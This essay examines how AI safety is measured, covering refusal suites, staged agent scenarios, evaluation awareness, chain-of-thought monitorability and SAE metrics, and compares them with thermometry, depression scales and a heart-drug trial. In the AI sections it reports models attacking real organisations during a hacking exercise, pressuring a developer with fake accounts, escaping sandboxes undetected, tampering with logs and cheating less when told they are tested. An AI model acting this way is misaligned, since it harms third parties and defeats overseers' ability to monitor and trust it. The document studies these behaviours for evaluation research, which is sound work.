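A refusal suite is a list of harmful requests. Researchers send each one to the model, sometimes disguised with a jailbreak, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the reply gave real help. The score is either the share of requests the model refuses or the attack success rate, which is the share that get real help. Unlike a question about ethics, a refusal suite measures what the model does, though only in text.

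HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardised important parts of the procedure. But success rates still depend on what the attacker is allowed to do, how many attempts each request gets, which judge decides and what defences are switched on, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, and organisations make these choices differently. The number of attempts alone can change the picture completely. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

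1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 2%, independently of the others, a model fails on 2% of requests when the attacker has one try and on 87% when the attacker has a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so the true rise may be slower. Even so, one company could report 2% and another 87% for the same model, and both could be correct.

This is mostly a reporting problem, which researchers can solve by setting the number of attempts in advance. Saturation, which Stewart and colleagues found in most of the refusal datasets they examined, is harder to fix. Refusal suites are still useful for measuring resistance to misuse, as they were built to do. They lost standing as measures of alignment because a model can refuse every harmful request from a user and still do something harmful on its own initiative.

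### From answers to actions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on that model will act. Their argument applies to any test that describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model to judge it or choose a response, including ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI. MACHIAVELLI had passed the Safetywashing test, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can measure something other than capability and still fail to measure safety.

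Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such tests rest on two assumptions. The first is that behaviour in a few situations carries over to others. The second, which they think people neglect, is that a bare language model's answers carry over to the same model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a stream of information. They compare bare and scaffolded models on inputs, outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing.

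Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's main example concerns a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. In the agent version, the news appears in a cheerful company email, between lunch plans and a fire safety policy, with no mention of copying and no question to answer. The agent would have to notice the email, work out what it implies and act through a series of commands. The model's questionnaire answer would predict its behaviour as an agent only if it could accurately forecast what it would do and truthfully report it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical.

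Some evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

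In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the situation in simulation for AISI. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This was close to a direct test of the questionnaire method, which failed it. They saw similar results, though less prominently, in models from other companies.

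Researchers therefore turned to staged scenarios. They give an agent a task, leave a harmful option within reach, and measure the share of runs in which the agent takes it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, so nothing the agent does can reach the outside world. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In this test, a more capable model got a worse safety score, the opposite of the pattern for TruthfulQA.

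### When the model recognises the test

A staged scenario measures what researchers want only if the agent behaves in it as it would in earnest. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate m when it takes a scenario to be real and at rate m′ when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a test in a share a of runs. The measured rate is

(1 − a) · m + a · m′

For example, an older model might misbehave in 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests (m = 20%) and in none of those it does (m′ = 0). If it recognises 25% of tests (a = 25%), it scores 15%. A newer model with the same m and m′ but a = 95% scores 1%. Someone comparing only these scores would conclude that misbehaviour had almost disappeared, when only the model's ability to recognise a test had changed.

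Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, became the standard example. In the figures usually quoted, its rate of misaligned behaviour in staged scenarios rose from 0% to about 8% after researchers suppressed internal activity that they associated with recognising a test. Both figures should be treated as unconfirmed.

Neither number measures how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved for its users, since the 0% comes from a model that may have known it was being watched and the 8% comes from an altered model facing temptations that ordinary users rarely present. Altering a network's activity can also cause odd behavior unrelated to tests, so the comparison needs a control in which researchers suppress unrelated activity just as strongly. A rate near zero in that control would be good evidence that recognizing the test had lowered the original score, whereas a rate of 7% would mean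 that recognition explained very little of the gap. The two numbers are more useful together than separately because they give a rough estimate of the size of a flaw that the original score could not reveal.

A much simpler experiment on a newer model gave a similar result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a self-described tentative post by peralice on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs of a scenario built to tempt agents into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Peralice had earlier seen Fable 5.2 cheat hardly at all in most environments of an unfinished benchmark and had wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, but the model did cheat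 on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw. The added sentence was tested in only one environment, and peralice picked it as the most "telling" of the changes from an earlier post, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other environments or wordings.

The formula with m and m′ is still too simple, because a model may respond to what it thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions that agents faced in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's objective shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated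 a wrong objective. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that in AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Evaluation awareness can thus make a model look better or worse than it is, and can cause harm when the model is mistaken. So Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the test, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score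 alone.

In a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews, AISI described current oversight as relying on properties that models happen to have, including a limited ability to game evaluations. According to a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, the experts disagreed about whether evidence from such traps is meaningful at all.

### How easily could a monitor catch it?

If tests before release cannot guarantee that an agent will behave well, it has to be monitored while it works. Companies commonly use another language model to read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts), or both. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect bad behaviour. It is a different target from alignment, since a badly aligned model may be easier to monitor than a well-aligned one.

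*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, argued for preserving the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Reading that reasoning offers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but this chance may be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and they need a way to measure it. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) called for standard evaluations, and the independent evaluator METR published *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which treats a monitor's measured performance as a guide to how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

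OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* describes several ways to score monitorability. Researchers can change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the agent. They can pose a problem with few workable solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the agent used. Or they can give the agent a secret harmful side task, determine from the outcome whether the agent succeeded, and check whether the monitor noticed. In each case the score has to reward the monitor for clearing runs without the behaviour being tested for, as well as for catching runs with it. Multiplying the share caught by the share cleared would be a simple way to do this. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs and clears 90% of harmless ones would score 0.72, and one that flags every run would score 0.

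A monitorability score depends on both the agent and its monitor. OpenAI found that letting a weak monitor think for longer raised the score, as did asking the agent follow-up questions. A laboratory could therefore report better monitorability without changing the agent, so results from different years are hard to compare unless the monitor stays fixed.

OpenAI's early results were encouraging. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes most leading reasoning models as fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning as easier to monitor. In a later post, OpenAI still called its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. By November the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two proxies: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning,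 and how well it can control what the reasoning contains. Models get better at solving problems without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in pretraining, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested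 models.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for the latest model tested, code-named DERWENT. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off.

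Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, and the 45% figure excludes those runs. Undetected escapes therefore happened in at most about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure measures monitorability, meaning how hard the model is to catch once it tries to escape, while the 16% figure also depends on how willing it is to try. A company could truthfully quote the lower figure to sound reassuring.

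Models also react to being monitored. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI acknowledged the same of Astra. Astra's agents had also tried to tamper with their own activity logs, though their reasoning in those cases was still transparent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Its monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

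The definition of monitorability is not quite settled either. Two AISI publications from December 2, 2026 define it differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a system, while *Technical primer* defines it as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The second definition is broader, since one can catch an agent deleting a file without knowing why it did so. The sandbox test measures only monitorability in the first sense.

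### Would a better definition have helped?

Calibration and cheating are both reasonably clear targets, but their metrics failed in different ways. The Brier score was the wrong formula for comparing models from the start. Peralice's cheating test may have worked well enough on Fable 5.1, whose behaviour hardly changed when it was told about the benchmark, and then become misleading for Fable 5.2. The scenario and the meaning of "took a shortcut" were the same, but the new model responded to being measured. A metric can fail in this way even if everyone agrees about the target, so having to replace it is not by itself a sign of confusion.

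Someone who holds the undefined-target reading can reply that evaluation awareness showed the definition had been incomplete from the start, since nobody wants a model that behaves well only in tests. If researchers had defined an aligned agent as one that behaves equally well whether or not it believes it is being tested, Sonnet 4.5's 0% would not have passed for a measure of alignment. They would still have had to measure how the model behaves when it does not believe it is being tested.

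The reply is right about the target, since researchers could have foreseen without experiments that a clever system might behave differently under observation. It is less convincing about the procedure, which an operational definition must also specify. Researchers cannot set a model's beliefs directly. They can suppress some internal activity, add a sentence to the prompt or compare tests with real use, and these methods may give different results. Adding a sentence about testing changed Fable 5.2's behaviour a great deal, Fable 5.1's very little and that of OpenAI's agents not significantly. A careful definition written in 2024 would probably have required researchers to vary whether the model believes it is in a test. But researchers needed experiments to learn that they should also vary the model's belief about the *purpose* of the test, which Hsu and Arnesen found to matter more.

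Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. This adds another metric, but one that uses the agents' ordinary work as its reference.

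## What did changing measures mean in other sciences?

Comparing an agent's behaviour in tests with its ordinary work, as OpenAI now does, only helps if somebody can measure that work. Scientists in other fields have also had to check one imperfect measure against another. Physicists compared thermometers for two centuries and arrived at a single, very exact quantity. Psychiatrists have hundreds of depression scales and still disagree about whether the scales measure the same thing. Cardiologists relied on a count of irregular heartbeats until a trial showed that drugs that lowered the count were killing patients.

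### How thermometers came to agree

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, quotes Halley's complaint and lists the candidates people proposed. These included melting butter, the heat of blood, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear.

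Even the boiling point of water was an unreliable reference for thermometers. When the Royal Society appointed a committee to study the problem in 1776, the best thermometers disagreed about the boiling point by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of the disagreement. But after the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, the water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. Henry Cavendish proposed putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, which gave scientists a usable fixed point long before they knew why it was fixed. The method worked partly by luck. A century later, John Aitken found that dust-free steam can cool below its normal condensing point without condensing, and ordinary air contains enough dust to prevent that.

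Two fixed points still leave everything between them open. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, because their makers marked them that way. In between, they disagreed:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means law-like). We want to know a quantity X, here temperature, but can observe only Y, the height of the liquid. To infer X from Y, we need a law, X = f(Y). Testing that law would require values of X as well as Y, but we can't observe X.

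De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 °C and 100 °C should give 50 °C, and he could calculate the temperature of other mixtures from their proportions. In a mixture calculated to be at 40 °C, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he declared mercury the best liquid. But his calculation assumed that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which was disputed. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

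In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers with hardly any theory. He reasoned that a real temperature has only one value in a given situation, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree. In his tables, reproduced in NYU's slides, when an air thermometer read 350 °C, two mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read 360.5 °C and 354.0 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

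He could show that mercury thermometers, as a type, gave inconsistent readings, but he had not proved that air shows the true temperature. Several types of thermometer might each have been consistent and still have disagreed with one another. A thermometer filled with a different gas did differ from the air thermometer by nearly 3 °C at around 320 °C.

### A definition that depends on no substance

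William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on air or any other substance. His first attempt, in 1848, used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work as heat passes from a hot place to a cold one. Thomson defined a degree so that a unit of heat passing from one body to another one degree colder always yields the same work. His scale was far from existing practice, and a body at 200 °C on the air thermometer was at about 180 on his.

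James Joule then persuaded him that engines turn some of the heat into work, which Carnot's theory did not allow. In 1854 Thomson adopted a new definition:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat that a reversible engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at T₂. If such an engine takes in 373 units of heat at the boiling point of water and gives out 273 at the freezing point, the two temperatures are in the ratio 373 to 273.

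Thomson defined his temperature scale using a perfectly reversible engine, which nobody can build, so he still needed a way to measure temperature on it. He and Joule found one by forcing gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature as it passed through, and a thermometer filled with it would match Thomson's scale exactly. Real gases usually cool slightly, and one can calculate a real gas thermometer's error from the amount of cooling. According to NYU's slides, an air thermometer read 0.04 °C too high at 40 °C and 0.41 °C too low at 300 °C.

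There is a circle here, because the experimenters relied on ordinary thermometers to find out what was wrong with ordinary thermometers. Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with it openly in 1887. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, p₀ is standard pressure, T₀ is the temperature of melting ice and φ is the gas's small departure from the ideal. Calculating φ requires the true temperature T, which is unknown. So one puts in the air thermometer's reading, calculates φ, corrects the thermometer and repeats with the corrected reading. The initial error does little damage. At 40 °C, using a temperature that is wrong by 0.04 °C changes φ by about 0.04%, and φ itself is below one part in a thousand.

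Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, a process of "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one". People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, then used thermometers to correct that sense. If you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer shows that it has one temperature. Chang distinguishes enrichment, which adds something such as numbers to an existing standard, from self-correction, which changes it. NYU's slides compare the process to Newton's method for solving equations, which uses each guess to compute a better one. That method can fail to converge if the first guess is bad, and nothing in Chang's account guarantees that a science will converge.

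The latest replacement came in 2019, when scientists redefined the kelvin. Since 1954 they had defined it as 1/273.16 of the temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour can coexist. They now define it by fixing the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before agreeing to the change, the international committee on thermometry required measurements of the constant by at least two fundamentally different methods and a combined uncertainty below one part in a million. Ice, water and vapour still coexist at 273.16 K to within about 0.0001 K, so household thermometers did not need replacing.

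### Depression scales

*Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement* (Fried, Flake and Robinaugh, 2022) compares the measurement of depression today to thermometry in Halley's time. Researchers have published more than 280 measures of depression in the past century but seldom retire one. More than 90% of antidepressant trials still use the Hamilton scale, which dates from 1960. The scale's long use is therefore little evidence that researchers have settled what it measures.

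The popular depression scales were designed for different purposes. Max Hamilton designed his for hospital patients who already had a diagnosis, and it relies on signs a clinician can observe, such as slowed speech. Aaron Beck's questionnaire emphasises pessimism and worthlessness, which are central to his theory of depression. Stuart Montgomery and Marie Åsberg started with a longer list of items and dropped those on which 64 patients had not improved after taking antidepressants. That made their scale sensitive to treatment, but it also meant that the drugs' effects helped define the condition they were supposed to treat.

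Eiko Fried compared the content of seven common scales in *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017). Between them, the scales ask about 52 different symptoms, of which 40% appear on only one scale and 12% on all seven. Fried measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of symptoms two scales share divided by the number that appear on either. The average was 0.36, which is what two scales with 15 symptoms each would score if they had 8 in common. (Fried later published a correction, and the 2022 review gives 0.31 as the average for the scale that overlaps least with the others, where the original abstract has 0.27.)

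The index depends on how finely one divides the symptoms. In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the items of the same seven scales into broader categories. This produced only 20 symptoms, and the average overlap rose to 0.574. Böke and colleagues still consider the scales substantially different.

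Scales with low overlap may still have the same target. One measles checklist could cover fever and another spots, and both would detect the same disease. If the symptoms of depression have a common cause, different scales could sample different symptoms and still rank patients alike. Correlations between scales are therefore better evidence than overlap, and Fried and colleagues report that these are often only around 0.5. Noise can account for some of the shortfall. If two scales each had a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores would correspond to about 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 between the things they measure, which would still leave a good deal unshared.

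Some results give more support to the idea that different measures share a common target. *Development and Validation of an Item Bank for Depression Screening*, a simulation study of an adaptive test for the Chinese population, found correlations of 0.66 to 0.94 between the test's scores and three older scales. However, all four are self-report questionnaires, so they may agree partly because they share a method.

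Fried and colleagues doubt that the symptoms have a common cause. They cite a study of 3,703 patients with the diagnosis, who had more than 1,000 different combinations of symptoms. As an example of an alternative, they describe a theory that the symptoms cause one another, though they do not claim it is correct. On this theory, bad sleep makes it hard to concentrate, which lowers mood, which makes sleep worse. A total score would then have no hidden quantity to estimate, and researchers should measure how the symptoms interact. Fried and colleagues recommend epistemic iteration, starting from the existing scales but with an explicit theory that the results can contradict.

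The disagreement affects treatment. In 350 trials that used the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, researchers set 28 different thresholds for admitting a patient, from 5 points to 34. Drug trials mostly use clinicians' ratings, which show larger improvements, while trials of behavioural therapy mostly use questionnaires that patients complete. Differences between the two treatments' results therefore partly reflect the different measures. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* recommends using several scales and trusting a conclusion only if it holds on all of them.

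A better instrument may also measure less of the condition. The newer PROMIS depression scale is more reliable and has stronger evidence of validity than some of its predecessors, but it concentrates on low mood and loss of pleasure. *Disentangling depression in women with diabetes* warns that it may miss fatigue and poor sleep. Whether the narrower focus is an improvement depends on whether those symptoms are part of depression, which statistical refinement can't settle.

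### Fewer irregular beats, more deaths

Heart attacks often leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which a chamber contracts before it has filled. A portable recorder counts these beats accurately, and survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the beats can turn into a fatal rhythm, so doctors thought drugs that reduced the count were likely to save lives.

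The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Researchers first gave patients one or more of three drugs and checked whether the extra beats subsided. Only patients whose beats subsided entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The proxy had therefore improved, at least at first, in everyone in the comparison.

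*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results that stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one additional death for every 21 people treated.

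The researchers continued with the third drug, moricizine, and enrolled patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmia. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they also stopped this trial early because mortality was higher, even though the drug had suppressed the beats.

The count of extra beats was a good predictor in untreated patients but a bad guide to treatment. A symptom can accompany danger without causing it, and a drug that removes the symptom may do harm of its own. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the additional deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply, conditions in which the drugs were dangerous. A better recorder would not have revealed that the drugs were dangerous in these conditions.

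Unlike psychiatrists, the cardiologists had a target everyone could recognise. Once they counted deaths, a single trial was enough to discredit the proxy. But the result applied to a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then avoided the drug in patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that it harmed them.

### Four tests for a new measure

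These histories suggest four checks for a new measure, though none is foolproof. The new measure should agree with the old one where both apply, old scores should be convertible into new ones, independent methods should converge on the same value, and the new measure should explain the old one's errors.

Bridgman required his pressure gauges to agree with the old measure. Chang is less strict. He holds that a new standard should respect the old one as far as is plausible but may correct it, as when people trusted the thermometer over the two hands. A new measure can therefore disagree with the old one without having failed. Agreement is not always evidence of success, either. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because people marked them to agree there. In CAST, extra heartbeats were associated with deaths among untreated survivors but not among people taking the drugs, for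 whom doctors most wanted to rely on the count. Researchers need to check agreement under the conditions in which they will use the measure.

Conversion requires a rule that turns an old score into a new one, so that past results keep their meaning. Thomson's two temperature scales have such a rule, because readings on the first are proportional to the logarithm of the temperature on the second, apart from the choice of zero. Readings from a water thermometer can't always be converted, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 °C to 4 °C and then expands. The column stands at about the same height at 0 °C and 8 °C, so no rule can recover the temperature from the height alone.

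A conversion can also exist on paper and be nearly worthless. Fried and colleagues cite a method for translating Beck scores into Hamilton scores by matching percentiles, so that the 60th percentile on one scale becomes the 60th on the other. One could match people's heights to their incomes in the same way. Suppose the two scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation r. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the converted score is then

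√(2 − 2r)

At r = 0.5 the error is 1, the same as giving every patient the average score. The conversion may be accurate for the group but almost useless for a particular patient. Conversions also become unreliable outside the range in which people checked them. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and converted the result into degrees Fahrenheit. According to NYU's slides, his critics thought he had put the temperature of red heat too high and had no reason to assume that clay shrinks in proportion to temperature.

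Agreement between different methods is harder to achieve by accident. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, uses the example of Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the jittering of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan obtained it from the charge on oil drops, an experiment in which the same jittering was only a nuisance. Other researchers used the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. The methods relied on different assumptions but gave similar values. Isaac concludes that such agreement reveals a stable feature of the world, though not that the theories describing it are correct. Chang is more cautious and denies that we can judge scientific progress by its closeness to the truth, but researchers can check whether methods agree without settling that question.

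Agreement between methods can mislead when the methods are less independent than they look. Three questionnaires may agree because the same person answered them all in the same mood. Methods may also disagree because they are crude, even though the quantity is real. The case of Wedgwood's critics is less clear-cut. According to Chang, each of their alternative ways of measuring very high temperatures was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

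Explaining the old measure's errors is the most demanding of the four. Joule and Thomson could say why an air thermometer was wrong, in which direction and by how much at each temperature. In CAST, counting deaths showed that the beat count had misled doctors but did not by itself show why. Explanations can also be made up afterwards. Dalton and Haüy could each explain why De Luc's mixtures were not at the temperature he had calculated, but they disagreed about whether the true temperature was higher or lower. An explanation deserves credit when it predicts the size of an error that nobody has yet measured.

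### Are these histories chosen with hindsight?

Temperature is a famous case because the effort to measure it succeeded. A list of such successes will make changing measures look promising, however many other sciences changed theirs and failed. We can't estimate how often a field with unsettled measures goes on to settle them from three cases picked for their contrast. We can't use these cases to confirm the four tests either, since the tests come from them.

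The objection is weaker against the tests than against the analogy, because scientists could apply some of the tests before they knew the outcome. Regnault rejected mercury for high temperatures in the 1840s, before Thomson had published the modern definition. In the same science, anyone could see at the time that William Irvine's theory of heat was failing, because the estimates of absolute zero based on it did not converge. Irvine held that a body's heat equals its heat capacity multiplied by its temperature above absolute zero. When ice melts, its capacity rises by ΔC while its temperature stays the same, so the heat it absorbs should be ΔH = TΔC. Dividing the heat by the change in capacity gives T, and so the position of absolute zero. Irvine's result was −900 °F. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace obtained figures between −600 °C and −14,000 °C, and Dalton's ranged from −4,000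 °F to −11,000 °F.

But absolute zero does exist, at −273.15 °C. The scattered values were good evidence that Irvine's theory was wrong, but only weak evidence that there was nothing to measure. Failing the tests is not enough to show whether a field has a bad method, a bad definition or no target.

The judgement is harder still because a measure can take more than a century to mature. Thomson's second definition came 161 years after Halley's complaint, and an observer who applied the four tests in 1693 would have found that thermometers failed most of them. The Hamilton scale is only 66 years old. The tests are therefore more useful for judging one replacement than for predicting the fate of a whole science.

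Which history is the closest match also matters. A thermometer only slightly changes the temperature of the water it measures, but Fried and colleagues suggest that patients may be less candid in a clinical interview than on a questionnaire. Perrier likens measuring AI to psychological testing, because researchers in both fields infer hidden attributes from indirect signs. For some dangerous behaviour, however, AI researchers are closer to the cardiologists, since an attack on a real computer network is an event they can count.

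## Do old and new metrics measure the same thing?

Interpretability researchers have no events to count, such as deaths or network attacks, so they have to check their metrics against one another or against artificial cases where they know the answer. Enough data exist to apply the four tests from the history of measurement to scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), scores for circuits and the share of neurons that people can understand. The newer SAE metrics do badly on agreement, conversion and convergence. Work on circuits does well on the last test, explaining the old measure's errors. For neurons, nobody has yet made the comparison that would show whether the old and new metrics measure the same thing.

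### One autoencoder, scored five times

In May 2026 Chanin audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench, the suite that had largely replaced the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as a measure of SAEs. Chanin scored one SAE repeatedly, tracked other SAEs' scores during training, and compared scores with the ground truth in an artificial network. All three checks were needed because a metric can pass one and fail another. For example, a metric that gave an SAE the same arbitrary score every time would pass the first check.

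For that first check, Chanin took an SAE with about 65,000 features, made for the small language model Gemma-2-2B, and ran each evaluation on it five times, changing only the random seed. The SAE was identical each time, so any difference between the scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores must differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before one can say with 95% confidence that the difference is real. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and the 2.78 is large because five runs give only a rough idea of s.

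| Metric | Mean score | Noise as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
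| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The noisiest metric in the table is more than a hundred times as noisy, relative to its mean, as the least noisy one. For targeted probe perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score, so after one run a researcher could not confidently rank an SAE that scored 0.094 below one that scored 0.17.

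Regnault made much the same check when he compared mercury thermometers with one another. Most of the SAEBench metrics pass it. Researchers can also average out the noise by running an evaluation several times, so noise alone would be a poor reason to abandon the two worst metrics.

### Scores that fall as training goes on

The second check gave a better reason. Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Training should improve an SAE, so a sound metric should generally rise. When the evaluations deleted 500 features, the scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both fell, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of 10 features. Averaging cannot correct a score that moves in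 the wrong direction. These are the two metrics that Chanin advises researchers to stop using.

Chanin then tried a harder and more realistic comparison. Researchers usually want to know whether a small change to a design helps, so Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels. Training each version three times from different random starts made it possible to separate differences between versions from variation due to the random start or the moment of measurement.

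Only 7 of 34 metrics distinguished the versions better than chance, and many of the 34 are the same evaluation at different settings. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, the older approach. Three of the other 30 metrics also succeeded: two settings of the probing evaluation with 113 datasets, and one part of RAVEL, the fact-editing test. The automated ratings did not, although they had varied little when Chanin rescored a single SAE.

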